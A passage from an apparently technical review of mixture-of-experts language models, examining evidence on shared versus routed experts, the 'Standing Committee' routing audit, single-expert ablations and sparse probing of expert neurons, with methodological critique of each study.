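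Another, simpler explanation for the small gains is that the added experts are the lowest-ranked ones and, as in DeepSeekMoE 2B, have small gate values. They can't change the output much next to two shared experts at full weight.

This difference in weight exists before training starts. kexue.fm estimates its size by assuming that all experts initially write vectors of equal length at right angles to each other and that the router's scores follow a standard normal distribution. It then calculates the factor that would make the routed part as long as the shared part. For DeepSeek-V2 this factor is about 16, the same as DeepSeek used. For DeepSeek-V3 it is 2.83, and DeepSeek used 2.5. For 2 shared experts and 6 selected from 64, it is about 9. Li, Ma and colleagues include no such factor in their layer formula, so the shared part of their models probably began about nine times as long as the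 routed part.

The paper's checkpoints cannot show whether training widened or narrowed this gap, because the earliest comes after about 1.5 billion tokens, when the imbalance is already present. The paper infers the dynamics from the state of the model at three points and does not measure the gradients, the signals used to update each parameter.

The gradients give some reason to doubt that a long shared output hides the differences between routed experts from the router. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the gate value of a selected expert is

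$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i}=\delta\cdot E_i(u).$$

The shared output does not appear in this expression. It can still have an indirect effect by changing $\delta$. For instance, later layers normalize the residual stream, so a given change to the stream has less effect when the vector is longer. But the signal to the router does not shrink in proportion as the shared output grows, although one would expect it to from expert variance.

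The gradients for a routed expert's own parameters are multiplied by its gate value, so they tend to be smaller than those for a shared expert. This difference may matter less than it appears to, because the models were trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size and so removes much of any constant difference in scale.

MirrorMoE tests the explanation by changing the training. Early in training, the router fills some of a token's places with experts that have very low affinities. Their gate values are so small that they contribute almost nothing, so the token in effect uses fewer experts. The size of this reduction varies by token and layer, and the model gradually returns to normal routing. As the table shows, the method helped every model with shared experts but did almost nothing for models without them, except the smallest. The models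 without shared experts also differ slightly in depth and number of experts, but the contrast is consistent across sizes. This supports the claim that shared experts make the router somewhat harder to train.

Other experiments make it less likely that this difficulty is a lack of exploration. When Li, Ma and colleagues made the smallest model explore more by sampling its routed experts according to their affinities, perplexity rose from 54.78 to 55.74. They suggest that the added instability may outweigh the benefit of exploration. Restricting the combinations simply by starting with four active experts and increasing the number to eight did not help much either. Perplexity was 54.91 or 54.19, depending on the schedule, compared with 51.77 with MirrorMoE. More than a third of MirrorMoE's improvement in this model came from a change in how it balances the load among experts.

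Training the same pairs with a scaling factor of about 9 would be a more direct test. If the shared experts no longer dominated and running more experts helped both designs equally, the initial difference in weight would be enough to explain the results. Without that test, it is uncertain how well these results apply to models like DeepSeek-V3, whose developers corrected for that difference.

### Imitating a dense layer with shared and sparse neurons

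A single-layer experiment also provides evidence about what shared neurons contribute, and its measure does concern variation between inputs. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) tested whether sparse mixtures of experts could closely approximate feed-forward networks from the middle of small dense models. It used distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), with the feed-forward networks as teachers.

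For two of the three models, a sparse student sometimes matched a dense student while using an eighth as many active neurons. This advantage almost disappeared when Boix-Adsera replaced the real inputs with random ones that had the same mean and covariance. The sparse structure therefore depends on the patterns that text produces inside a model as well as on the teacher's weights.

The comparison relevant to shared experts used layer 3 of Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, as the teacher. Each student ran 256 neurons per token. Some were shared and ran for every token, and a router selected the rest from a large pool, treating each neuron as a separate expert. The students trained on about 4 million input vectors from Wikipedia text. Error was the fraction of the variance in the teacher's output that the student failed to reproduce.

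The error was 0.0297 with no shared neurons. It was 23 percent lower, at 0.0228, with 128 shared and 128 sparse neurons, the lowest of the four splits. The other two splits, one of which had 64 shared and 192 sparse neurons, each had an error of 0.025.

A student with shared neurons can represent fewer functions than a purely sparse one with the same number of active neurons, because the sparse student's router could select the same neurons for every input. Boix-Adsera therefore suggests that the shared neurons help because they make the student easier to train. A division that is easy to learn need not correspond to any division in the function being learned, and the teacher here had no shared or routed parts.

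A student that returned the same vector for every token would explain none of the variance. But this does not show that the shared neurons explain much of it, because they might supply the average output while the sparse neurons reproduce the differences between tokens. Fixing the sparse part of the trained student at its average and measuring the error with only the shared neurons varying would show how much of the variation the shared neurons account for.

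The improvement is also modest, from 97.0 to 97.7 percent of the variance explained. Boix-Adsera gives one result for each split, the best of three learning rates, so some of the difference may be chance. The students learned a single layer in isolation, using fixed inputs, and the experiment did not test how their errors would affect the model's predictions. Experts in full language models usually have hundreds or thousands of neurons and are trained together with all the other layers.

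The experiment is reasonable evidence that some shared computation can make a layer easier to learn. But the best split may be specific to this layer and training method, since the split barely changed the loss of DeepSeekMoE 2B.

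## Routed experts that act as shared ones: the Standing Committee audit

Developers add shared experts to handle common work so that the routed experts can specialize. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported that a few routed experts in each layer receive most of the routing weight whatever the subject of the text, even in a model that already has shared experts. They named this group the Standing Committee.

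If the Standing Committee audit is correct, the split between a model's shared and routed parameters does not match the split between its general and specialized ones. This is plausible, but the audit measures routing at only one token per question, and much of the concentration it reports results from how it measures concentration.

### How the audit selects a committee

The procedure, called COMMITTEEAUDIT, uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. The procedure treats each layer separately:

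1. It runs every question through the model and records the router's weight for each routed expert at the last token.
2. It averages these weights over all questions $x$ in a domain $D_\tau$. The average for expert $i$, $c_{i,\tau}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_\tau}[G(x)_i]$, is called the expert contribution index, although it measures routing weight and not output.
3. It keeps a domain only if the routing of its questions is sufficiently distinct from that of the most similar other domain.
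4. It ranks the experts in each domain by their average weight. Any expert outside the top $K$, the number the router selects per token, gets rank $K+1$.
5. It keeps the experts that reach the top $K$ in more than 80 percent of domains. With nine domains, that means at least eight.
6. It computes the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank across domains. The committee is the Pareto-optimal set, the experts for which no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

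The last step largely determines the size of the committee. An expert that ranks first in every domain has the best possible mean and no variance, so it excludes all others, no matter how many of them also recur. In the first layer of OLMoE, for example, expert 49 is the only member. Even if the mean and variance were unrelated, the rule would select an average of only 2.45 of six candidates, or 2.72 of eight, so a small committee is weak evidence of a compact core.

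The procedure also assesses experts one at a time. It does not check whether committee members run on the same tokens, so Wang, Xu and colleagues go beyond what they measured when they call the group a "coalition".

### Committee sizes and shares of the weight

Wang, Xu and colleagues used Jaccard similarity (the number of experts in both of two top-$K$ sets divided by the number in either) to measure how stable the selection is across domains. It averaged 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, two domains therefore typically share about 7.5 of their top 8 experts, compared with one for random sets.

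The averages in the table below are calculated from the paper's results for each layer. The second-to-last column shows the share a committee would have if all the experts selected for a token received equal weight.

| Model | Shared experts | Routed experts (selected) | Committee size, range and average | Average share of routing weight | Share under equal weights | Layers with a share above half |
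|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 64 (8) | 1–3, 1.7 | 26% | 21% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 128 (8) | 1–5, 2.5 | 36% | 32% | 5 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 64 (6) | 1–4, 2.3 | 43% | 39% | 10 of 26 |

The committees receive more than half of the routing mass in only 15 of 90 layers, although the paper's abstract describes a group that "consistently captures the majority of routing mass". The largest share is 70.5 percent, for four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which is close to the 67 percent that four of six equally weighted experts would have.

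DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the highest average share despite its shared experts, which suggests that adding shared experts does not stop some routed experts from recurring across subjects. The comparison doesn't show that shared experts increase concentration, because the model's router selects six experts instead of eight, which raises the share of each. The shares also exclude the shared experts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all experts receive equal weight and approaches one when a few receive everything. It averaged 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. But even if $K$ of $E$ experts split all the weight equally, the coefficient would be $1-K/E$, or 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these models. So if the router keeps selecting the same experts, most of the inequality comes from how few it selects.

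Changing the number of selected experts in OLMoE replaced most committee members but left the committees similar in size. With six experts selected instead of eight, 39 percent of the original members remained, and with four, 17 percent. With 12 or 16, fewer than 30 percent remained.

### Question words and chemical symbols

To find out what committee members do, Wang, Xu and colleagues examined which tokens the routers of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B send to them. They linked a token to a member when it repeatedly activated that member in at least three domains. Words such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose", question marks, and common words like "the" and "in" went to the same members. Chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon were spread over many experts. The researchers concluded that the committee handles reasoning structure and syntax, while peripheral experts handle domain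 knowledge.

Requiring three domains favors this result, because "the" appears in every domain and a financial term rarely appears in three. Receiving the word "Suppose" doesn't make an expert a "reasoning controller", the paper's term, because the expert might only recognize how questions begin. The examples come from the two models without shared experts, so they don't show what a committee adds in a model that has shared experts.

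### What a split by label would miss

The labels "shared" and "routed" describe when an expert runs. A routed expert that the router selected for every token, always with the same gate value, would be mathematically identical to a shared expert with a smaller output. Attribution by label would still count its work as routed. Write $\mathcal{C}$ for the routed experts that do general work. The layer's update then has three parts:

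$$\sum_{j}E^{\text{shared}}_j(u)+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}\cap\mathcal{C}}g_i\,E_i(u)+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}\setminus\mathcal{C}}g_i\,E_i(u).$$

If these parts add 2, 3 and 1 to a token's logit, the shared experts account for 33 percent of the increase, but general computation accounts for 83 percent. In a model like OLMoE, a split by label would attribute nothing to shared computation, even though some of the model's routed experts presumably do work that all text requires. A split by label can also count specialized work as general, because a shared expert can do specialized work, as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE appears to do when it recalls facts.

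This argument holds even if the audit identified the wrong experts. It means an expert's function has to be measured separately from its label, and routing at one token may be a poor measure of that function.

### One token in one question format

In contrast, Wang, Chen and colleagues found in their fine-tuning study of DeepSeek-V2-Lite that tasks had almost none of their most used experts in common. They counted routing over whole passages from very different tasks. The audit compares the last tokens of questions that all have the same format, so the shared format may explain much of the overlap in the audit.

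Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this by repeating the audit of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. Committees of one to four experts appeared again and received 12 to 66 percent of the routing weight. But in the 14 layers with results for both datasets, only 8 of the 32 committee members found on MMLU were also members on web text. That is more than the one match expected by chance, but most of the supposedly general experts did not carry over.

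In a published reply, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest that committees reflect information common to the inputs, perhaps because the datasets share syntax. They note that a router is a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors receive similar scores. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. Their routing diverged once the model began to generate an answer.

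The reply attributes this similarity to the first tokens of the model's output, which hardly vary with the prompt and which the late layers may already be preparing to produce. The same could be true of MMLU, where every answer is one of four letters, so a committee in a late layer might consist of experts that help produce a letter. However, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found no comparable effect in a model without reasoning training, and they did not repeat the audit on the same three models.

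### Load balancing and routing over longer texts

The usual training penalty for uneven use of experts should work against a committee. In their reply, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show how, using a simplified model in which each token's vector is $h_i=\mu+\xi_i$. Here $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ varies. A router with matrix $P$ computes the scores

$$Ph_i=P\mu+P\xi_i.$$

If $P\mu$ favors certain experts, the router tends to select them for every token. The penalty therefore pushes the entries of $P\mu$ towards a single value, and adding the same value to every score changes neither the softmax nor the selection. They found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, but not in two models that balance their experts without such a penalty.

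A model can balance its use of experts overall and still rely on the same few at particular tokens. If DeepSeek-V2-Lite used its routed experts equally, each would process 9.4 percent of tokens. An expert that ran on the last token of every 100-token question, and on 9.4 percent of the rest, would process 10.3 percent. The load-balancing penalty would hardly change, but this expert would appear in the audit's results for every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that load balancing may hold models back by suppressing a natural core of experts, but they do not test this.

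Measurements over many tokens show less sharing of experts between domains. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, recorded routing for 500,000 tokens of encyclopedia text and as many of code. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has one shared expert and 256 routed experts per layer. Expert use was uneven in both domains, with Gini coefficients of 0.58 and 0.49, but the 64 most used experts for each domain overlapped by 16 percent, less than the 25 percent expected by chance. However, encyclopedia text and code differ more than most pairs of MMLU subjects.

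Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report evidence of domain-specific experts in ten models, while *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports that routers tend to form a small set of generalist experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that, in a late layer of OLMoE, the features that best predict when the router selects an expert fall into about 11 distinct clusters of meaning per expert. An expert that recurs across subjects could therefore be responding to a different narrow pattern in each, which would make it neither a generalist nor a domain specialist.

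### Measuring what the experts write

Routing weight is not contribution, and routing statistics can be poor predictors of what an ablation will damage. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, used a measure that includes the size of the output. They scored each neuron $n$ in a routed expert over the tokens $t$ of a text by

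$$I_n=\Bigl(\sum_t\bigl[g(t)\,h_n(t)\bigr]^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\lVert w_n\rVert,$$

where $g$ is the expert's gate value, $h_n$ the neuron's value and $w_n$ the vector it writes. They then compared the highest-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons per layer in six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two samples from the same domain had 58 to 74 percent of these neurons in common, and samples from different domains had 15 to 24 percent. Since chance would give about 6 percent, some neurons do appear to serve several domains, but far fewer than the audit's overlap between experts would suggest.

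These results are compatible if an expert runs in many domains but uses different neurons in each. Such an expert would look general in a routing audit even though its output was largely domain-specific. The same measurements support the concern about question format. Multiple-choice samples shared 67 percent of their top neurons with each other, and free-text samples shared 61 percent. Samples with similar content but different formats shared 35 percent.

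Ablation is also needed to test whether the committee affects the answer, because size alone does not show this. Wang, Xu and colleagues masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the remaining routing weights. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.19, depending on the layer. In layer 10, where the committee is a single expert, it fell to 0.09.

The damage seems too great to come only from lost knowledge or reasoning. With the committee in layer 26 masked, the model answered 62 percent of the questions and got 5 percent of those answers right, while random guessing among four options would get 25 percent right. The masking may have disrupted how the model produces an answer, which would be consistent with these experts preparing the answer letter.

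Rescaling the remaining weights may also have contributed. Chen and Yao found that selecting four experts instead of eight in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.65 points with the usual rescaling, but by only 0.35 points with weaker rescaling. The strength of the routed output can therefore matter more than the loss of half the selected experts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random experts, or other experts that run equally often, for comparison. A repeat of the test could add those controls, cover ordinary text and several question formats, and measure the norms of the experts' contributions at every token. If committee members do general work, removing one should increase the loss by similar amounts in all domains, while removing a peripheral expert should mainly affect its own domain. Removing a committee member and a shared expert from DeepSeek-V2-Lite,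 separately and then together, would also show whether their work overlaps.

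## DeepSeekMoE 16B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite: whether one routed expert carries the layer

A router can select the same few experts across many texts without the model depending on any one of them at a given token. Two studies seem to disagree about whether it does. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) reported that in DeepSeekMoE 16B, the selected expert with the largest gate value leads to nearly the same prediction as all six selected experts together. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese removed single routed experts from three models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and found that an expert's gate value poorly predicts how much damage its removal does.

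Both DeepSeek models have 2 shared and 64 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and select 6 of the routed ones per token, so the number of experts can't explain the disagreement. It probably comes from what the studies measured. If the routed experts change a token's vector only slightly, any one of them will seem able to replace all six.

### Decoding the top-ranked expert

Chaudhari and colleagues used the logit lens, the same direct conversion of a layer's vector into next-token scores that underlies the neuron scores for Qwen1.5-MoE. With $u$ for the residual stream after attention, and the selected experts numbered in order of gate value, they compared

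$$H_1=u+g_1E_1(u)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_6=u+\sum_{i=1}^{6}g_iE_i(u).$$

On English, French and computer code, the two vectors gave almost the same next-token distribution, and $H_1$ decoded to roughly the same token as the layer's full output. The paper illustrates this with single sentences and does not report how often the results agreed. The cosine similarity of $H_1$ and $H_6$ was high in all 27 layers and reached 0.95 in some, where one means the vectors point the same way and zero means they are at right angles. Selecting one expert per token instead of six raised perplexity by only 5 percent. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the top-ranked expert shapes most of the output and that developers could prune many of the others.

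A 5 percent rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.05 in loss. But the paper's graph shows the logarithm of perplexity, and if the 5 percent refers to that, the loss rises by more. For a model with a loss of 2, the loss would rise by 0.1 and perplexity by 10.5 percent.

Either figure is small, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite behaves similarly. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports results for a version of the model with a quarter of its experts already pruned. A rule that skips some of the selected experts cut the average number used from 6 to 2.42. Perplexity rose by 2.8 percent on one collection of text and 5.2 percent on another, and average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 57.6 to 55.4 percent. With an average of 3.9 experts, the model did slightly better on all three measures than with all six.

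### Whether the comparison includes the shared experts

The formulas for $H_1$ and $H_6$ contain only the residual stream and routed experts. The paper's formula for the layer's output also omits the shared experts, although according to the text, the layer adds their output to its own. If the calculations follow these formulas, the cosine similarity compares two vectors that both lack the shared experts' output.

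The comparison with the layer's full output differs because only that output includes the shared experts. If $H_1$ decodes to the same token, then removing five routed experts and both shared ones doesn't change the token. This makes it doubtful that the top-ranked expert determines it. The residual stream may already favor the token before any expert runs. Decoding $u$ alone would test this, but Chaudhari and colleagues don't report that control.

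Their logit lens formula also adds $u$ to a vector that already contains it under their layer formula. This is probably a notation error. If the code does the same, it counts the residual stream twice, which makes the two vectors look even more alike.

The perplexity test runs the model with fewer selected experts, presumably leaving the shared experts in place. Each token then passes through three of its usual eight experts in every layer. The test therefore shows at most that one routed expert is enough alongside two shared experts, although the paper's title calls one expert "all you need".

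### A similarity of 0.95 from six equal experts

A short calculation shows how little the cosine similarity depends on the top-ranked expert. Let $r$ be the length of the residual vector and $a_i$ the contribution norm of expert $i$. If all these vectors are at right angles to one another, the dot product of $H_1$ and $H_6$ is $r^2+a_1^2$, which is also the squared length of $H_1$. Therefore

$$\cos(H_1,H_6)=\sqrt{\frac{r^2+a_1^2}{r^2+\sum_{i=1}^{6}a_i^2}}.$$

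Suppose all six experts matter equally, each contributing a vector of length 1, and the residual vector has length 7. The table shows the similarity between the sum with all six experts and several reduced versions of it. In the last two rows, both vectors also include a shared part of length 7.

| What remains | Similarity to the sum with all six |
|---|---|
| One routed expert, with the residual left out of both vectors | 0.41 |
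| Residual and the top-ranked expert | 0.95 |
| Residual and any other selected expert | 0.95 |
| Residual alone | 0.94 |
| Residual, shared part and one routed expert | 0.98 |
| Residual and shared part | 0.97 |

The top-ranked expert supplies only a sixth of the squared length of the routed output here, yet the similarity matches the highest that Chaudhari and colleagues report. Removing every expert lowers the similarity by only 0.01. The same dilution lowers expert variance in models with shared experts.

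In the real model the vectors are not exactly at right angles, and the paper doesn't give their lengths. One expert may well dominate the routed output, but the similarity would be high either way, so it can't distinguish one dominant expert from six equal ones. Comparing $g_1E_1(u)$ with the routed sum, without the residual, would distinguish them. The similarity would then be near 1 if one expert dominated and near 0.41 if all six contributed equally.

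DeepSeekMoE does not rescale its gate values to sum to one, which makes a small routed output more likely. According to *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025), DeepSeek-V2 kept the softmax, but DeepSeek-V3 switched to normalized gate values. The balance between the routed part and the rest could therefore differ in newer models.

### Removing one expert at one token

Engmann and colleagues tested whether statistics about an expert predict what the model loses without it, as much work on pruning assumes. They computed four statistics for each expert over a whole body of text: how often the router selects the expert, the norm of its activations, how much those activations vary, and its average gate value when selected.

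At each of 200 token positions in encyclopedia text, they ranked the selected routed experts by one of these four statistics. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and recorded the change in loss on the next token, then did the same for the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually increase the loss more. They repeated this for each statistic in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. They never modified the shared experts.

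They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the average difference between the two losses divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It was below 0.23 in all 60 cells. Because testing so many cells produces some low p-values by chance, they required both a t-test p-value below 0.0025 and agreement from a Wilcoxon test, which depends less on extreme values. No cell met both conditions.

These statistics are averages over many tokens, so Engmann and colleagues also ranked the experts by their gate values at each token. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, $d$ was between 0.068 and 0.098 in the five layers, and no result was significant. If the differences were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.098 would mean that the expert with the largest gate value mattered more than the one with the smallest at 54 percent of positions.

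This is weak evidence that gate values have no effect at all. With 200 positions and a p-value threshold of 0.01, which corrects for testing five layers, the t-test would detect a true effect four times in five only if $d$ were at least about 0.24. All five values for DeepSeek-V2-Lite are also positive, which would happen by chance about once in 32 times if the layers were independent. Gate values could plausibly have a small effect, but not one large enough to identify the expert responsible for a prediction.

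The ablation also misses any effect that an expert's output has on later tokens through attention, because it measures the loss only on the next token.

### The one signal, in OLMoE's last layer

In OLMoE's last layer, $d$ for the token's own gate values was 0.231 (t-test, p = 0.0013). Engmann and colleagues treat this as the only signal in the study that remains significant after correction, and as evidence that 200 positions were enough to find an effect.

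The OLMoE signal is weaker than that suggests, because its p-value on the Wilcoxon test is 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01 for this part of the study. The study rejected a very similar result for the variability of activations in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer ($d$ = 0.222) because its Wilcoxon p-value of 0.036 was too high. If both tests have to meet the corrected threshold, the OLMoE result fails as well. The gap between OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in the last layer is also too small to be reliable with these samples, so it can't show that shared experts weaken the link between gate values and importance.

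Gate values do predict the size of an expert's contribution. Engmann and colleagues measured how far a layer's output moves when they remove an expert, which equals the norm of that expert's contribution. Across the 60 routed experts in a layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, this distance correlated with the routing weight at 0.56 to 0.74. The average distance also grew about fortyfold from the first layer to the last in both Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. But no layer of Qwen1.5-MoE showed a reliable link between gate values and the damage from removing an expert, so a larger contribution is not enough to make the prediction depend on a particular expert.

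### Seven of eight experts removed

OLMoE has no shared experts, so it helps test whether shared experts make routed experts dispensable. Engmann and colleagues removed its selected experts cumulatively in one layer at a time, starting with the largest gate value, at 500 positions per setting. Removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in the five layers they tested between layer 0 and layer 9, and by 0.431 in layer 15, the last layer.

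The remaining experts had the smallest gate values, so these layers had lost nearly all of their routed output, and they had no shared output to compensate. Shared experts therefore can't be the whole cause of the redundancy. The residual stream carries the token's vector past every layer, and a single layer out of 16 may change it too little to matter much.

A minority of tokens depend heavily on the missing experts, which the averages don't show. The median rise in loss was below 0.02 in every layer, but at the most affected 5 percent of positions, the loss rose by at least 0.43 in layer 0, 0.71 in layer 9 and 2.63 in layer 15. An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may be looking at one of these tokens.

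Small losses in single layers can also add up. If the loss were about 0.05 in each of the first 15 layers, the average of the five tested, and 0.43 in the last layer, the total would be about 1.2, which would reduce the typical probability of the correct token by 70 percent. Removing experts from every layer at once may do more or less damage than this sum. In the recall experiments described earlier, OLMoE lost most of its factual recall when it ran only one expert per layer.

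Chaudhari and colleagues cut the number of experts DeepSeekMoE 16B selects from six to one, and its performance fell far less than OLMoE's. Its shared experts, which OLMoE lacks, may limit the damage when the cut affects every layer. The measures used for the two models are too different to confirm this, because average perplexity can rise only slightly even when a model loses much of its factual recall.

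### Overlap among experts selected together

If one selected expert can replace the others, the experts might be doing similar work. Tian, Xu and Li tested this in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*. For each routed expert, they collected the vectors that the router sent to it and used the 128 directions that best describe them to define the expert's subspace. They tested layers 7, 14 and 28 of DeepSeekMoE 16B, excluding the shared experts.

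The experts' subspaces overlap heavily. Tian and colleagues found that the average distance between two experts' subspaces was 0.95, 0.95 and 1.01 times the typical distance between one expert's overall subspace and the subspaces of small clusters of its inputs in the three layers. Inputs to two different experts therefore differ in direction about as much as inputs to the same expert do.

The router still makes meaningful choices within this overlap. With the experts' average input subtracted, the subspaces of the selected experts left 8 to 10 percent of the squared length of a token's vector unexplained. Other sets of experts with similar workloads left 14 to 19 percent. The ratio between these figures was larger than in any of the other five models in the study.

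Tian and colleagues then asked whether the router combines experts that complement one another. Let $q(s\mid S)$ be the fraction of the still unexplained squared length that expert $s$ explains once the higher-ranked experts $S$ have explained their part. They compared the selected expert with a rival $r$, the best-scoring expert that the router had not selected, and then exchanged the companions $S$ for other sets $W$:

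$$D=\bigl[q(s\mid S)-q(r\mid S)\bigr]-\operatorname{mean}_W\bigl[q(s\mid W)-q(r\mid W)\bigr].$$

A positive $D$ would mean the selected expert is especially useful beside its actual companions. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, the selected expert explained 2.6 percentage points more than its rival beside its actual companions and 8.4 points more beside other companions. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a $D$ of −5.8 points. $D$ was negative for every rank in all three layers.

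Each selected expert is a strong candidate on its own, but the experts' subspaces overlap considerably. Some overlap is expected, since the router selected all of them for the same vector. The subspaces also describe only the experts' inputs, and two experts can respond to the same direction by writing quite different vectors.

Tian and colleagues therefore also measured predictions. They started with only the top-ranked routed expert in a layer, added the others in order of rank, and recorded how much the loss fell at each step. The totals below are sums of those results.

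| Position of the layer | DeepSeekMoE 16B, five experts added | OLMoE, seven experts added |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Halfway | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Last layer | 0.025 | 0.231 |

In DeepSeekMoE 16B, only 4 of the 15 steps produced a reliable improvement, and each of these added the second- or third-ranked expert. In OLMoE, 17 of 21 steps did. The DeepSeekMoE figures support the main observation in *MoE Lens* with a better measure, because they come from the model's actual predictions. The larger gains in OLMoE would also be consistent with DeepSeekMoE's shared experts already doing part of what the added routed experts do in OLMoE, although the two models differ in many other ways.

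An expert that adds little to a finished model may still have helped during training. Tian and colleagues trained two versions of a small six-layer model, one that selected 1 of 4 experts and one that selected 2 of 8 experts half as large. The second version uses fine-grained segmentation with $m=2$, at practically the same parameter count and computation. It reached a lower loss in all three pairs of runs, averaging 5.12 compared with 5.23.

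### Whether it matters which expert remains

The findings that one routed expert is nearly enough and that gate values barely predict damage are compatible, since both would hold if most layers needed little from their routed experts at most tokens. Showing that the top-ranked expert has a special role would require evidence that keeping it works much better than keeping another.

We can roughly compare the top-ranked and lowest-ranked experts in OLMoE, because Tian and colleagues kept only the top-ranked of the eight and Engmann and colleagues kept only the lowest-ranked. In the last layer, the loss was 0.23 higher than normal with only the top-ranked expert and 0.43 higher with only the lowest-ranked. Near the middle of the model, it was 0.025 higher with the top-ranked expert and between 0.02 and 0.07 higher with the lowest-ranked, depending on the layer. The two studies used different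 versions of OLMoE and different text, but their results suggest that rank matters mainly at the end of the model.

For DeepSeekMoE 16B, the closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Tian and colleagues replaced experts. Replacing the top-ranked expert raised the loss more than replacing the other five together. The differences were 0.037, 0.025 and 0.114 in the three layers. This supports a special role for the top-ranked expert. But if the substitute runs at that expert's large gate value, it could raise the loss by writing the wrong vector, even if the original expert's vector wasn't necessary.

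*Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) avoided this problem by working only with experts that the router had already selected. In the last layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Li assigned the total gate value of the six routed experts to one of them at a time and left the shared output unchanged. The router's top-ranked expert was the best choice in 3 of 24 examples from encyclopedia text and 4 of 24 from web text, while chance would give 4. On web text, giving that expert all the routed weight raised the loss by 0.004. Giving it to the best expert, which can be identified only by trying all six, lowered the loss by about 0.009.

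The samples are tiny, but the results agree with those of Engmann and colleagues for the same model. Results were similar for OLMoE, where the expert the router ranked highest was the best one in 17 percent of 128 examples, compared with 12.5 percent by chance.

A better guide to an expert's importance exists, but it needs information from later layers. Let $m$ be the routed output, $M$ the sum of the selected gate values, and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. For a small change, Li estimates the improvement from assigning all the weight to expert $j$ as

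$$-\delta\cdot\bigl(M\,E_j(u)-m\bigr).$$

In OLMoE, this estimate identified the best expert 50 percent of the time. Li also trained several networks to predict the same ranking without the gradient, but they failed. Gate values therefore show how the layer combines its experts, but finding out which expert the prediction depended on requires following the experts' outputs through the rest of the model. Measurements of individual features, like those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, can show whether expert contributions are more concentrated for those features than for the overall loss.

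Permanently deleting experts can badly damage a model, even where single experts are interchangeable at most tokens. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) reports that a model lost all language ability after half its experts were removed at random, but lost only about 15 percent of its performance with the best selection of experts to remove. Permanent deletion affects every token in every layer, so it also removes the few experts that the model can't function without.

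## Twelve models compared: whether sparser routing makes experts easier to label

Removing an expert shows how much a model depends on it, but not what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues studied the second question in a paper from April 2026, revised in May. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones and concluded that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense networks. They reported that this difference grows as routing gets sparser. They then had a language model write a one-sentence label for each of about a thousand experts.

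Reliable labels would make attribution more useful, because researchers would know what an expert does as well as its share of an output. But several choices in the method favor models with many experts, and a trend with sparsity does not show that smaller experts are easier to label.

### Finding a concept in a single neuron

The study starts from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions. A neuron then responds to several concepts, and each concept involves many neurons. Herbst and colleagues expected sparse routing to reduce superposition.

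They tested this with $k$-sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's neurons whether a token has some property, such as being a verb. A $k$-sparse probe can use only $k$ neurons. To choose them, the researchers calculated for each neuron $j$

$$a_j=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[h_j\mid y=0]\,\bigr|,$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's value and $y$ is 1 for tokens that have the property. The probe uses the $k$ neurons with the largest $a_j$. If it works well with one neuron, then some neuron tracks the concept closely. If it needs dozens, the network spreads the concept over many neurons.

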